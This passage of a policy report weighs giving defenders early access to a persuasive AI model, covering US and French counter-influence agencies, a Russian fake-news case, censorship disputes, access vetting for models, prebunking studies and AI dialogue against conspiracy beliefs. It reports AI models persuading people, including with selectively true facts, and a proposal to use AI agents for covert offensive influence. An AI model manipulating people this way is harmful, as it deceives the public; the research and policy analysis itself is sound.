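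Just Security's *What Just Happened?* described the ODNI center as the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign influence operations. ODNI calls the center redundant because other intelligence offices already watch for them. Its press secretary said in October 2025 that the country's ability to counter them had "never been stronger", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America’s next information war*. Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, disputes that the center is redundant in Arab News' *Trump slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million*.

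The 2026 midterms were the first national test. In 2024, CISA ran a war room to exchange information with state and local officials, and it updated reporters every few hours. The day before the midterms, The New York Times reported that the agency would be largely absent, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Intelligence officials were still following Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence voters, but the cuts had made it hard to pass this information on to election officials, according to CNN reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes weaker cooperation with states and industry. So at least part of the problem was getting existing warnings to the people who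 needed them, which a more persuasive model would not fix.

States have replaced only some of the federal support they lost. *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026) cites an April survey of local election officials in which three-quarters said their state or local governments had provided no extra resources to make up for the federal cuts, and 6 percent said those governments had fully made up for them. Some officials have also stopped trusting CISA. When hackers put pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini on Arizona's portal for political candidates in June 2025, the secretary of state delayed telling CISA, no longer confident that it would cooperate in good faith. Many of CISA's former election experts have since helped launch an independent group, the Election Security Exchange. A developer that gave early access only to CISA would therefore miss many people with expertise in election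 security.

Researchers outside government have lost capacity as well. The Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the best-known university groups in the field, began winding down in 2024. American fact-checkers lost a major source of income when Meta ended its program with them in 2025. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, given to a British parliamentary committee in December 2025, describes "huge budgetary gaps" on both sides of the Atlantic and reports that platforms had restricted researchers' access to data.

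Jankowicz runs the American Sunlight Project, whose investigations give some idea of what a better model could add. The project found more than 1,100 accounts on X that repeatedly reposted Russian propaganda within 60 seconds of its appearance. The timing exposed these accounts, and would have done so whichever model wrote their posts. The project identified another network partly because its posts contained bits of code and mistranslated Russian words. Operators with a better model would make fewer such mistakes, so investigators may need to learn in advance what clues remain. Samples of the model's writing might be enough for that.

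Automation can also make up for a small staff. In 2024, three people at the Army's Criminal Investigation Division were able to deal with 242,000 social media accounts that impersonated officials because contractors had automated the search. But this searching and matching didn't require a model that can persuade people.

### Europe's agencies

European governments have been building capacity to counter foreign influence. Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency since 2022, and the European Commission announced a set of programs called the Democracy Shield in November 2025. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, tracks and publishes reports on foreign influence campaigns. It counted 107 against France in 2025, according to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026).

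France's agency, VIGINUM, dates from 2021 and belongs to the defense secretariat in the prime minister's office. By April 2026 it had documented 259 cases of manipulation, 174 of them linked to foreign interference, according to the Haut-Commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen* (2026). It is still fairly short-staffed, and according to an amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale, its teams needed 20 more full-time posts.

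Nicolas Roche, the head of the defense secretariat, explained VIGINUM's limits at a hearing that month, which is recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026). The agency uses only open sources and looks only for foreign operations, so it doesn't monitor what French people say to each other about France. The data-protection authority and an ethics committee supervise it. Until early 2026 it could collect data only from platforms with more than 5 million visitors a month. The government removed this threshold because some operations begin on very small platforms, and gave the ethics committee more powers in return.

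France is weaker at answering false claims than at finding them. Bruno Fuchs, who chairs the foreign affairs committee, told the hearing that refutation "remains imperfect" and that official accounts don't have the reach of those spreading disinformation. He also complained that Russia Today has more money than France's own international broadcaster. Fuchs was describing a shortage of audience and funds, which a persuasive model probably wouldn't fix. VIGINUM's January partnership with the public broadcaster France Télévisions (2026) might do more, because the broadcaster already has viewers.

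### One fake story, from warning to exposure

On February 5, 2026, Victor Cousin, a reporter at the newspaper *Le Parisien*, got a message from NewsGuard, an American service that investigates disinformation. NewsGuard suspected somebody had stolen his identity. A fake news site was using his name and photo on a story that linked President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. To make the byline look real, the operators had put his name on 91 earlier fake articles.

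The Economist reports that a pro-Russian account was the first to repost the story, followed by accounts that VIGINUM thinks were paid. VIGINUM attributes the story to Storm-1516, a campaign by Russian military intelligence. By the time the site went offline later that day, the story had more than a million views. Cousin says that because VIGINUM publicized the attack quickly, news coverage focused on the detection rather than the accusation.

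Defenders could have lost time at three points. First, nobody seems to have warned Cousin while the operators prepared the site and its 91 articles. Software that searches for copies of newspaper sites, or for new articles under a reporter's name, might have found the site and articles, but existing models can already do this. Second, the site stayed online for between a few hours and most of a day after NewsGuard's message. The length of this delay depends mainly on who can reach the hosting company and how quickly it responds. Third, VIGINUM had to work out who was responsible and publish its findings. A stronger model might have sped up the comparison with earlier Storm-1516 stories, but officials would still have had to check the result before accusing a foreign state.

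More persuasive writing would have saved almost no time. The public explanation was simple, since a reporter whose name appears on a fake article can just say he didn't write it.

A better model might help defenders decide which false stories to answer. NewsGuard counted 20 false claims by Storm-1516 about France between January 2025 and February 2026, with 194 million views in total. But some flopped, including a video claiming that a candidate for mayor of Paris would turn the Pompidou Center into a migrant shelter. Exposing a flop gives it attention it wouldn't otherwise get. VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, says in InCyber that attackers use generative AI to target communities very precisely. If a new model can predict what will persuade a particular group, VIGINUM could use it to guess which false stories will spread and answer those first. Nobody seems to have tested this, and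 defenders would need the new model only if it predicted spread better than existing ones.

### The censorship dispute

American critics think these organizations were harmful as well as inefficient. Rubio said the State Department office had spent millions of dollars to "actively silence and censor" Americans. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the office's predecessor "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

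Their best argument is that a social media company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a friendly warning from an intelligence agency as an order. ODNI gives an example from October 2020, when Twitter removed a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Shortly before that, according to ODNI, the office that later became the Foreign Malign Influence Center had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story, in the name of combating foreign influence. But this was an American newspaper's story about an American election, and news organizations later confirmed that many of the laptop's emails were genuine. People who make such mistakes may sincerely believe they are fighting foreign propaganda, but they still influence what voters can read just before an election, when there is little time to correct an error.

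Jankowicz has been a target of these accusations. In 2022 she led the Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board, which critics called a "Ministry of Truth". She says the board had no operational authority or budget, and that she was its only full-time employee. She replies to critics that private researchers have a constitutional right to study public posts and tell anyone what they find, including platforms and the government. The platforms then decide for themselves whether a post breaks their rules.

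She also disputes the scale of the alleged censorship. Critics accused one research project on the 2020 election of censoring 22 million tweets. The project had tracked that many tweets and identified 2,890 of them, or 0.013 percent, as violations of Twitter's rules. Twitter took no action on nearly two-thirds of these, so the project's reports led to action on roughly 1,000 tweets. Uren, who had dealings with the State Department's center, says it rightly focused on foreign interference.

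These figures are good evidence against the charge of mass censorship. They don't fully resolve the concern about official pressure on platforms, because wrongly suppressing one important story can do more damage than removing a thousand spam posts. That concern is a reason to restrict how officials talk to platforms, which the government could have done while continuing to monitor foreign operations. By mid-2023, well before the closures, agencies had largely stopped coordinating takedowns with platforms, partly because of lawsuits.

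The laptop case also happened during Trump's first term, under an office that his administration had created the year before. Whoever holds power can misuse this kind of office, so trusting the current officials isn't enough. VIGINUM's rules are a partial solution. Its test for foreign interference requires, among other things, a foreign actor, inauthentic methods and false or misleading content, which would rule out an open argument between French citizens. An AI-generated video announcing a military coup in France, which had more than 12 million views, met the test in December 2025.

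Giving these offices early access to a persuasive model would make the dispute harder to settle. So far, critics have accused them of removing speech. With the model, they could also produce speech to persuade citizens, which many supporters of their current work would probably oppose. Nobody can consent to that on behalf of a whole population, the way a client can consent to a security firm breaking into its network.

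### When a government is the persuader

Democratic governments run influence campaigns too. In 2020 and 2021 the American military used fake social media accounts to disparage China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines, as Reuters revealed in 2024. The military presumably saw this as a response to Chinese propaganda, but the campaign discouraged civilians in a friendly country from getting vaccinated.

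In a March 2026 cable, about a year after he closed the counter-propaganda office, Rubio told American embassies to run their own campaigns against foreign propaganda. He told them to recruit local influencers, academics and community leaders so that American-funded messages would feel locally organic. Satter (2026), in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*, reports that he also told them to work with military psychological operations units. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks embassies are well placed for this because of their local knowledge and relationships, and notes that such units have supported embassies for decades. Uren doubts that embassies can compete with well-funded, long-running campaigns. If the influencers don't disclose who is paying them, the embassies' campaigns would be hard to distinguish from the influence operations they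 are meant to counter.

Not all covert influence is equally objectionable. Uren describes a CIA operation that spread a false report that American forces had already found an airman stranded in Iran. The report distracted Iranian forces while the rescue went ahead. Uren considers this acceptable military deception because it was limited to one area and one objective and was unlikely to harm civilians.

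Private companies also do this work. Black Iceberg Holdings learned that North Korean soldiers in Russia had been subscribing to adult content creators. The company asked the creators to open a refrigerator on camera or mention a doctor's appointment, to show the soldiers what ordinary life was like elsewhere. Everything the soldiers saw was true, but its purpose was hidden from them.

In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke argues that the United States should use AI agents for offensive information operations. He is chief operating officer of the company FilterLabs.AI. In his view, commentators pay too much attention to content, because even an excellent message fails if it reaches the wrong people or comes at the wrong time. Agents could identify the websites and accounts that matter in a country, collect what they publish,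 notice shifts in opinion, suggest when and where to place a message, and write it. He proposes that the government not use these tools at home, that the content never encourage harm to civilians, and that people keep control at several points. But he writes that the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who use such agents themselves.

Yayboke's argument makes it harder to define a defender. An agency looking for hostile campaigns does the same work as one preparing its own, up to the point of writing the message. An agency could truthfully apply for early access to monitor foreign propaganda, then use the same system to produce its own. The ban on domestic use would also be hard to enforce online, since Americans can read an English-language post intended for foreigners.

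Governments can also answer propaganda openly. In September 2025, French diplomats set up FrenchResponse, an account on X that mocks false claims about France. Readers can see that the French government is speaking and discount what it says accordingly. An access program could require any government to identify itself when it uses the model to address the public.

Political parties are an even harder case. A candidate who appears in a forged video has a good reason to want help. But a campaign that got a more persuasive AI before its opponents would probably also use it to win votes. Giving it to both major parties wouldn't favor either one, but it would put smaller parties and independents at a disadvantage.

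### Who controls the list

At first, Anthropic decided for itself which organizations could use Mythos. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security teams in partner countries. A day after the ban, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The EU, which had just obtained an offer of access after weeks of negotiation, lost it within days. On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for selected American organizations. The restrictions ended at the start of July.

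OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June with a small group of partners that the government had vetted. The company opposed making this vetting standard in the long run, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. In July, Quartz (2026) summarized a CNBC report that a new program called Gold Eagle would require government approval of the partners in every new rollout. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that the requirement covered the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar group. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

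It is hard to check who is right, because the rules are secret. In August the administration finalized a framework for testing new models, but it had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing to become "trusted partners" without clear criteria. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

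*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that the administration has done this, and the center concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate.

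The choice of defenders would matter more for persuasion than for software. An organization that can't use Mythos still benefits when Apple or Microsoft uses it to repair software that everybody runs. But a party without access to a persuasive model would be worse off if its opponent had one than if nobody did.

Foreign defenders would be in a weak position too. VIGINUM might need Washington's approval to use an American model while the French government's account on X mocks supporters of the American president. A European agency could build its methods around a model and lose access to it mid-election because of an unrelated dispute. Letting developers decide who is on the list would avoid some of these problems, but developers are unelected and have political interests of their own.

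### Limits on the defenders

One remedy is to restrict what defenders can do with the model. A platform team could use it to sort suspicious posts or generate training samples for a detector, while the developer blocks requests for messages aimed at particular voters. The developer can enforce these limits as long as the model runs on the developer's own servers. Some requests are hard to classify, because a rebuttal written for elderly voters in one city is also targeted persuasion. A sensible rule might let defenders draft corrections only if they publish them under their own name.

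Giving access to **several independent recipients** would make it harder for one government or company to control the defense. A developer could choose a platform, a European agency, a university team and a group of newsrooms. They could check each other's findings, and if one lost its funding or independence, as several American bodies have, the others could continue. But the risk of leaks grows with the number of recipients, and their independence offers little protection if one government can veto the whole list.

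The developer could also **publish logs** of who has access, for what purposes and how often they use it. Publishing every query immediately would warn influence operators that investigators had found them, so the details would have to come out later, perhaps after a few months. The logs also wouldn't show what happens to text after someone copies it out of the system. VIGINUM's ethics committee, which publishes an opinion on the agency's annual report, could be a model for outside review. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. Similar rules could let rejected applicants challenge the decision.

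Restricting what recipients can do with access probably helps most, because it works even if the developer has misjudged a recipient. It also makes the choice of recipients less contentious, since the political views of a university lab's staff matter much less if the lab gets only a detector or a set of samples. France already separates some of these jobs. VIGINUM investigates foreign operations, while the foreign ministry runs FrenchResponse, so a developer could give early access to the investigators but not the diplomats.

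## Does prebunking protect people, and for how long?

Prebunking is the closest thing psychologists have to a software patch, because people get it before the attack. A new persuasive model could help with prebunking only if it revealed specific weaknesses that a lesson can address. The lesson would then have to reach most of the people at risk, and they would have to remember it when somebody tried to mislead them.

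### How inoculation works

The idea behind prebunking comes from the American psychologist William McGuire, who published his first experiments on it in 1961. He used beliefs that students had rarely heard anyone question, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments for the belief, while others read a few weak objections to it, each with a refutation. When the students later read a strong attack on the belief, those who had read the refuted objections resisted it better. McGuire compared this with vaccination, in which a weakened germ prepares the body for the real one, and called his account inoculation theory.

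A modern prebunk usually has two parts, a warning and a refutation. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* gives the example of a climate study that first warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people, then refuted the misleading arguments in advance. The warning is supposed to motivate people to defend themselves, and the refutation gives them counterarguments to use.

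Prebunking can help people resist arguments that the lesson didn't mention, whereas a software patch rarely protects against flaws it wasn't written to fix. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found this broader protection from prebunking.

A prebunk can address one claim or a technique that many false claims share. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) calls these issue-based and technique-based inoculation. Issue-based prebunks require somebody to know the claim beforehand, but *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that they have larger effects. Technique-based prebunks cover claims nobody has thought of yet, but viewers have to recognize the technique on their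 own in unfamiliar material.

### The video campaigns

The largest prebunking campaigns have taught people to recognize manipulation techniques. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five cartoon videos made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The videos covered emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six laboratory studies, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique being tested.

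The videos improved recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of 0.5 means the average viewer does better than about 69 percent of people who didn't watch. The improvement was smaller when participants judged which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.44) or which they would share (0.10 to 0.34).

The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of roughly five cents each. Within a day, some of them answered a single question about which technique a headline used. One headline claimed that people are either part of the solution or part of the problem. Viewers answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often than similar people who hadn't seen a video. That gain was just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Still, the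 ads cost only about a dollar for each additional person who could name the technique.

Before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, Google and Jigsaw ran a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's own surveys found an average improvement of 1.53 percent. If it held for everyone the campaign reached, even that small an effect would mean about 1.8 million more people recognized the techniques, though the campaign would have made no difference for almost all viewers.

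Biddlestone and colleagues also tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over and found effects of 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. Only about 3 percent of the participants they asked remembered seeing the video in the previous three months, but the paid campaign had run in just five of the 12 countries.

An Instagram campaign produced a much larger effect. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed young British users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, at $8.25 per thousand showings. When polled later about an invented headline, 60 percent of viewers recognized the manipulation, compared with 38 percent of a control group. The gap was still 22 points five months later.

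It is hard to know how much of this gap the video caused. Instagram didn't allow truly random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half of the video counted as viewers. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers approached 45,285 viewers and 188,137 people in the control group. Viewers were therefore about four times as likely to answer, which suggests they were more interested in the subject to begin with. The poll also had only two options, so the control group did worse than it would have by guessing at random.

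These campaigns show that defenders can afford to reach most of a population, but teaching people something with a short ad is much harder.

### How fast the protection fades

Maertens and colleagues measured the decay in five experiments with 11,759 people. In the first, participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the causes of global warming. Without a prebunk, the petition lowered participants' estimate of how many climate scientists agree from 84 to 80 percent. Among people who had read a prebunk just before, the estimate rose from 85 to 92 percent, so the facts in the prebunk more than offset the petition's effect. Other groups saw the petition days or weeks after the prebunk. The researchers also tested *Bad News*, a game in which players spread invented misinformation, and the video about emotional language.

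| Prebunk | Effect at once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured in this comparison | 0.23 |

*Effects in standard deviations, from Maertens and colleagues.*

How much people remembered of the lesson was the best predictor of whether the protection lasted. Feeling threatened or motivated mattered less. A second video that went over how to spot emotional language raised the effect after 29 days to 0.44, whereas a reminder that only repeated the warning left it at 0.26. For text, people who read the message twice showed a larger effect than those who read it once, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

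Other estimates of how long the effect lasts vary widely for the same kind of video. A 2025 paper on Twitter campaigns, which shares several researchers with these studies, cites an experiment in which the effect faded within 48 hours. On Instagram it seemed to last five months. The estimates may differ partly because answering test questions right after the lesson also strengthens memory. That would make protection look more durable in experiments that test people twice than it is among people who see an ad, most of whom never take a test.

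The climate prebunk kept about 38 percent of its effect after a month. In the British persuasion experiments of 2025, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with an AI remained after a month. These figures come from different measures on different subjects, but they give no reason to expect prebunking to last longer than AI persuasion. This may not matter much before an election, because defenders also know the date and can run their ads in the final week. They don't know in advance when fraud or a sudden crisis will occur, so they would have to keep repeating the prebunking.

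### Election rumors

Claims of election fraud suit a specific prebunk because they recur and the facts about how officials protect the vote are already public. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested one in the United States just before the 2022 midterms. The prebunk warned people that they might hear false claims and described security measures, using information from CISA. Another group read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election.

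In the control group, 71.8 percent said Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4 percent of those shown the prebunk and 76.1 percent of those shown the Republican sources. Among Republicans, who had more room to change, the prebunk raised the share from 32.5 to 38.5 percent, and the Republican sources raised it to 43.8 percent. A month or two later, some of the prebunk's effects on beliefs about fraud were still detectable, but most of the effects of the Republican sources were not. In a similar experiment in Brazil after the 2022 presidential election, the prebunk did better than statements by allies of the losing candidate, Jair Bolsonaro.

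Carey and colleagues then removed the warning from the American prebunk and kept the facts. Only this version significantly increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud, though the version with the warning made people better at telling true statements about fraud from false ones. They conclude that new factual information produced most of the benefit. A warning that somebody may lie about an election might also remind people that elections are in dispute, which could partly cancel the reassurance.

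This result fits poorly with the vaccine analogy, but it is useful to anyone planning a defense. Election officials already know how they check signatures and store ballots, so they don't need a persuasive model to find this out. A false story about a particular polling place would still require its own answer.

### Better judgment or more distrust?

Critics of prebunking argue that some of its apparent success comes from making people more likely to call any story fake, which helps them catch false stories without making them better at telling false from true.

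Suppose a reader sees 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and calls 60 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones false. If the same reader calls 75 of the false ones and 34 of the true ones false after a prebunk, the prebunk has made them more suspicious of headlines in general but no better at telling false ones from true ones.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two possibilities. It measures discrimination as

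d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of false headlines that the reader rejects and F is the share of true ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Before the lesson, d′ is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. With 75 and 34 rejections it is 0.67 + 0.41, which comes to about 1.09 again. If the reader had still rejected only 20 true headlines, d′ would have risen to about 1.5.

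Stafford describes the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed earlier studies of prebunking games and found that players had become more suspicious of all news but no better at telling true from false. In 2024, Hoes and colleagues collected new data and found the same pattern.

The proponents replied with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and people didn't become more suspicious or more trusting overall. Stafford finds this fairly convincing but points out that all the data come from the proponents' own experiments. If their false headlines are unrealistically easy to spot once you know the trick, all 33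 experiments share that flaw, and combining them doesn't make the evidence much better than a single experiment would.

The YouTube and Instagram polls can't show whether viewers learned to recognize manipulation or just became suspicious of headlines. Every headline in the polls was manipulative, so either change would have led to a good score.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, ran a test that avoids some of these problems. They used a language model to catalog the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and turned the catalog into a briefing that also told readers a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Then 749 Americans rated true claims and AI-written false ones from 1 to 7.

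The briefing didn't make people distrust true claims, which got almost exactly the same ratings with and without it. But it widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by only 0.23 points, which isn't statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points on unfamiliar subjects and by close to zero on familiar ones, which suggests that knowing the usual tricks helps somewhat when people don't know the facts. However, participants reported their familiarity with the subjects only after the briefing, and more dropped out of the long briefings than the short ones.

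The general distrust that critics worry about therefore seems avoidable, but the benefit that remains is small. Biddlestone and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations in telling reliable from unreliable information. Other methods can also help. *Combating misinformation*, a trial of nine interventions with 33,233 Americans, found that many of them helped people tell true headlines from false or misleading ones. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on 1,004 people and found that fact-checks and indicators shown with the post clearly reduced how accurate people rated misinformation to be. These methods don't depend on anyone remembering a lesson.

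### Ratings and behavior

Almost all of this evidence concerns what people say about a post. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* reviewed 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effects immediately. In 31 studies, participants rated how credible the misinformation was, and in 12 they said whether they would share it. A review of 40 more recent studies, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, also relies on perceived credibility and self-reported willingness to share.

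The results are less encouraging when researchers watch what people do. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) had 3,832 people scroll through a simulated feed and interrupted them with either the video on emotional language or a control video. The prebunk reduced sharing only when every post in the feed had been invented to test that technique. It had no reliable effect when the feed contained real tweets, or invented posts that used other techniques as well.

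People can recognize a trick more easily in a quiz, where the question tells them to look for one, than in a feed, where they have to think of looking while they scroll through recipes and football results. The participants in this experiment had just watched the whole video, which they couldn't skip. An effect that disappears under these conditions probably won't appear when people are on their phones a week later.

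But at least one such test has succeeded. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain on a simulated platform. Their prebunk reduced engagement with the posts more than labels marking posts as false did.

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to measure actual posting on Twitter. They chose followers of accounts that had posted misinformation, targeted some with the emotional-language video and others with a control video, and found no meaningful difference in what the two groups posted. In the first of their two studies, about 0.47 percent of each group's links led to unreliable sites.

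The researchers don't consider this good evidence that the video fails, because Twitter's privacy rules meant only about 7.5 percent of the people on their lists could have seen it. If the video had cut unreliable links by a tenth among those who did see it, the whole group's share would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.466 percent, which is too small a change to detect. A platform could run the same experiment properly, since it knows exactly who saw the ad.

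### Would early access make better prebunks?

Giving defenders a more persuasive model may not improve their prebunking lessons much. Much of AI's advantage over people in conversation seems to come from making many claims, and a 19-second video has no room for them. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that the effects of short lessons about a single technique last longer than those of broad lessons, because people remember them more easily. A more persuasive model might still find more memorable examples, and defenders could test this by comparing its lessons with those of a public model.

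AI can already write prebunking messages. *Beyond Belief* (2026) had language models write short ones and tested them on other language models. This is an inexpensive way to compare many versions, but a message that protects a language model won't necessarily protect a person. Guo and colleagues gave the same briefing to people and to GPT-4o-mini, which simulated survey participants. The gap between the model's ratings of true and false claims widened by 1.29 points, more than five times the average gain in people. A platform might therefore benefit more from briefing the model that screens its posts than from briefing its users.

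A stronger argument for early access is that defenders could use the model to see what arguments they will face. PHP's maintainers acted once they saw an attack demonstrated, and perhaps a collection of the new model's best arguments would prompt a health agency to act too.

The American company Aptima produced two papers that were funded because of this idea or inspired by it. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to write attacks on 972 press releases from ten agencies, most of them in defense research. For each release, each model wrote a statement and a social media post using each of 23 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to fear, for a total of 134,136 attacks. The paper then counted words associated with different moral values. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 most often used words about care and protection, while Llama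 3.1 most often used words about loyalty.

If models have different styles of attack, samples from an unreleased one could help defenders prepare. But word counts don't show whether readers would believe the attacks or whether real operators would choose them. An operator also decides what to attack and when, and defenders can't learn that from the model's style. Public models wrote all of these attacks, and two of those models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

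*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025), a paper funded by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), describes a system designed to use such forecasts. One AI agent attacks a text, a second identifies the technique, a third prepares a defense, and other tools estimate how well the defense worked. The researchers took attacks from an existing dataset instead of running the attacking agent. The models they tested recognized appeals to authority and fear fairly well but often missed red herrings, which distract the reader from the point.

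The defending agent was meant to remove the fallacies from a text. This might make a press release harder to attack, but it isn't inoculation in McGuire's sense, since no reader is warned or practices refuting a weakened argument. The evaluation measured properties of the text, such as sentiment and moral language, and involved no readers. So the project's design is reasonable for forecasting attacks, but it provides no evidence that forecasts protect anyone.

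The same knowledge also helps attackers. When Guo and colleagues gave a model their catalog of strategies, the believability of its false claims to simulated readers rose from 2.68 to 2.94 on the seven-point scale. Briefing the simulated readers more than reversed this increase. Guo and colleagues didn't repeat the test with people, so it is unclear which side would gain more from publishing the catalog.

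### Warnings against a persuader who can answer back

All the prebunking experiments above used fixed material, such as posts, headlines or a petition, but a chatbot can change its approach when somebody recognizes a trick. If the person objects that an argument appeals to fear, the chatbot can apologize and switch to statistics.

The August 2026 experiment suggests that knowing a chatbot wants to persuade you helps a little. But the opposition voters in Canada and Poland knew this too, and they still moved by about 10 points. A warning is better than nothing, but it leaves most of the effect in place and protects people far less than a patch protects software.

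True but selective facts are probably the hardest case. Costello and colleagues found that a model can promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments if it leaves out the context. The common lessons wouldn't expose this, because they teach people to look for loaded language, scapegoats or invented evidence, which a calm list of true facts doesn't contain. The closest existing lesson is the European video about taking information out of context. It might prompt people to ask what is missing, but they would still need to know the answer or look it up.

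A specific prebunk could supply the answer. For a subject such as vaccine safety, defenders could have the new model argue the misleading side thousands of times, collect the facts it uses most often, and publish the missing context for each. This is the most plausible use of early access for prebunking. Defenders wouldn't have to guess which techniques people might fall for, and the explanations would stay accurate after attackers got the model, even if readers forgot them. But this would work only for subjects that defenders can name in advance, and an attacker could tell the model to avoid the facts already explained.

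Defenders could test whether this is worth doing before they ask for special access. They could randomly give people no warning, a general warning, a prebunk based on a public model's arguments, or one based on the new model's arguments, and then have everyone talk with the new model. Suppose the new model moves unwarned people by 14 points, people who got the public model's prebunk by 9, and people who got the new model's prebunk by 8. Prebunking would reduce the shift by 6 points, only 1 of which would come from early access.

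The experiment should also include conversations in which the chatbot is honest. A warning that makes people resist every AI could lead them to reject corrections of their false beliefs.

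## Can AI dialogue correct false beliefs or train people to resist?

Prebunking has to reach people before the false claim does, but a chatbot can talk to them afterwards, ask what they believe and why, and respond to their specific reasons. If this works well enough, persuasive models could be used as a defense against false beliefs.

### The 2024 experiments

Most of this research builds on two experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). American participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. An AI model condensed this into one statement, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds by answering the reasons they had given. Afterward, they rated the statement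 again. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

Confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had hardly changed. It lasted much longer than in the British political experiments, where about half the effect was gone within a month. Perhaps this is because people hear new political arguments every week, while few hear much about the moon landing. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

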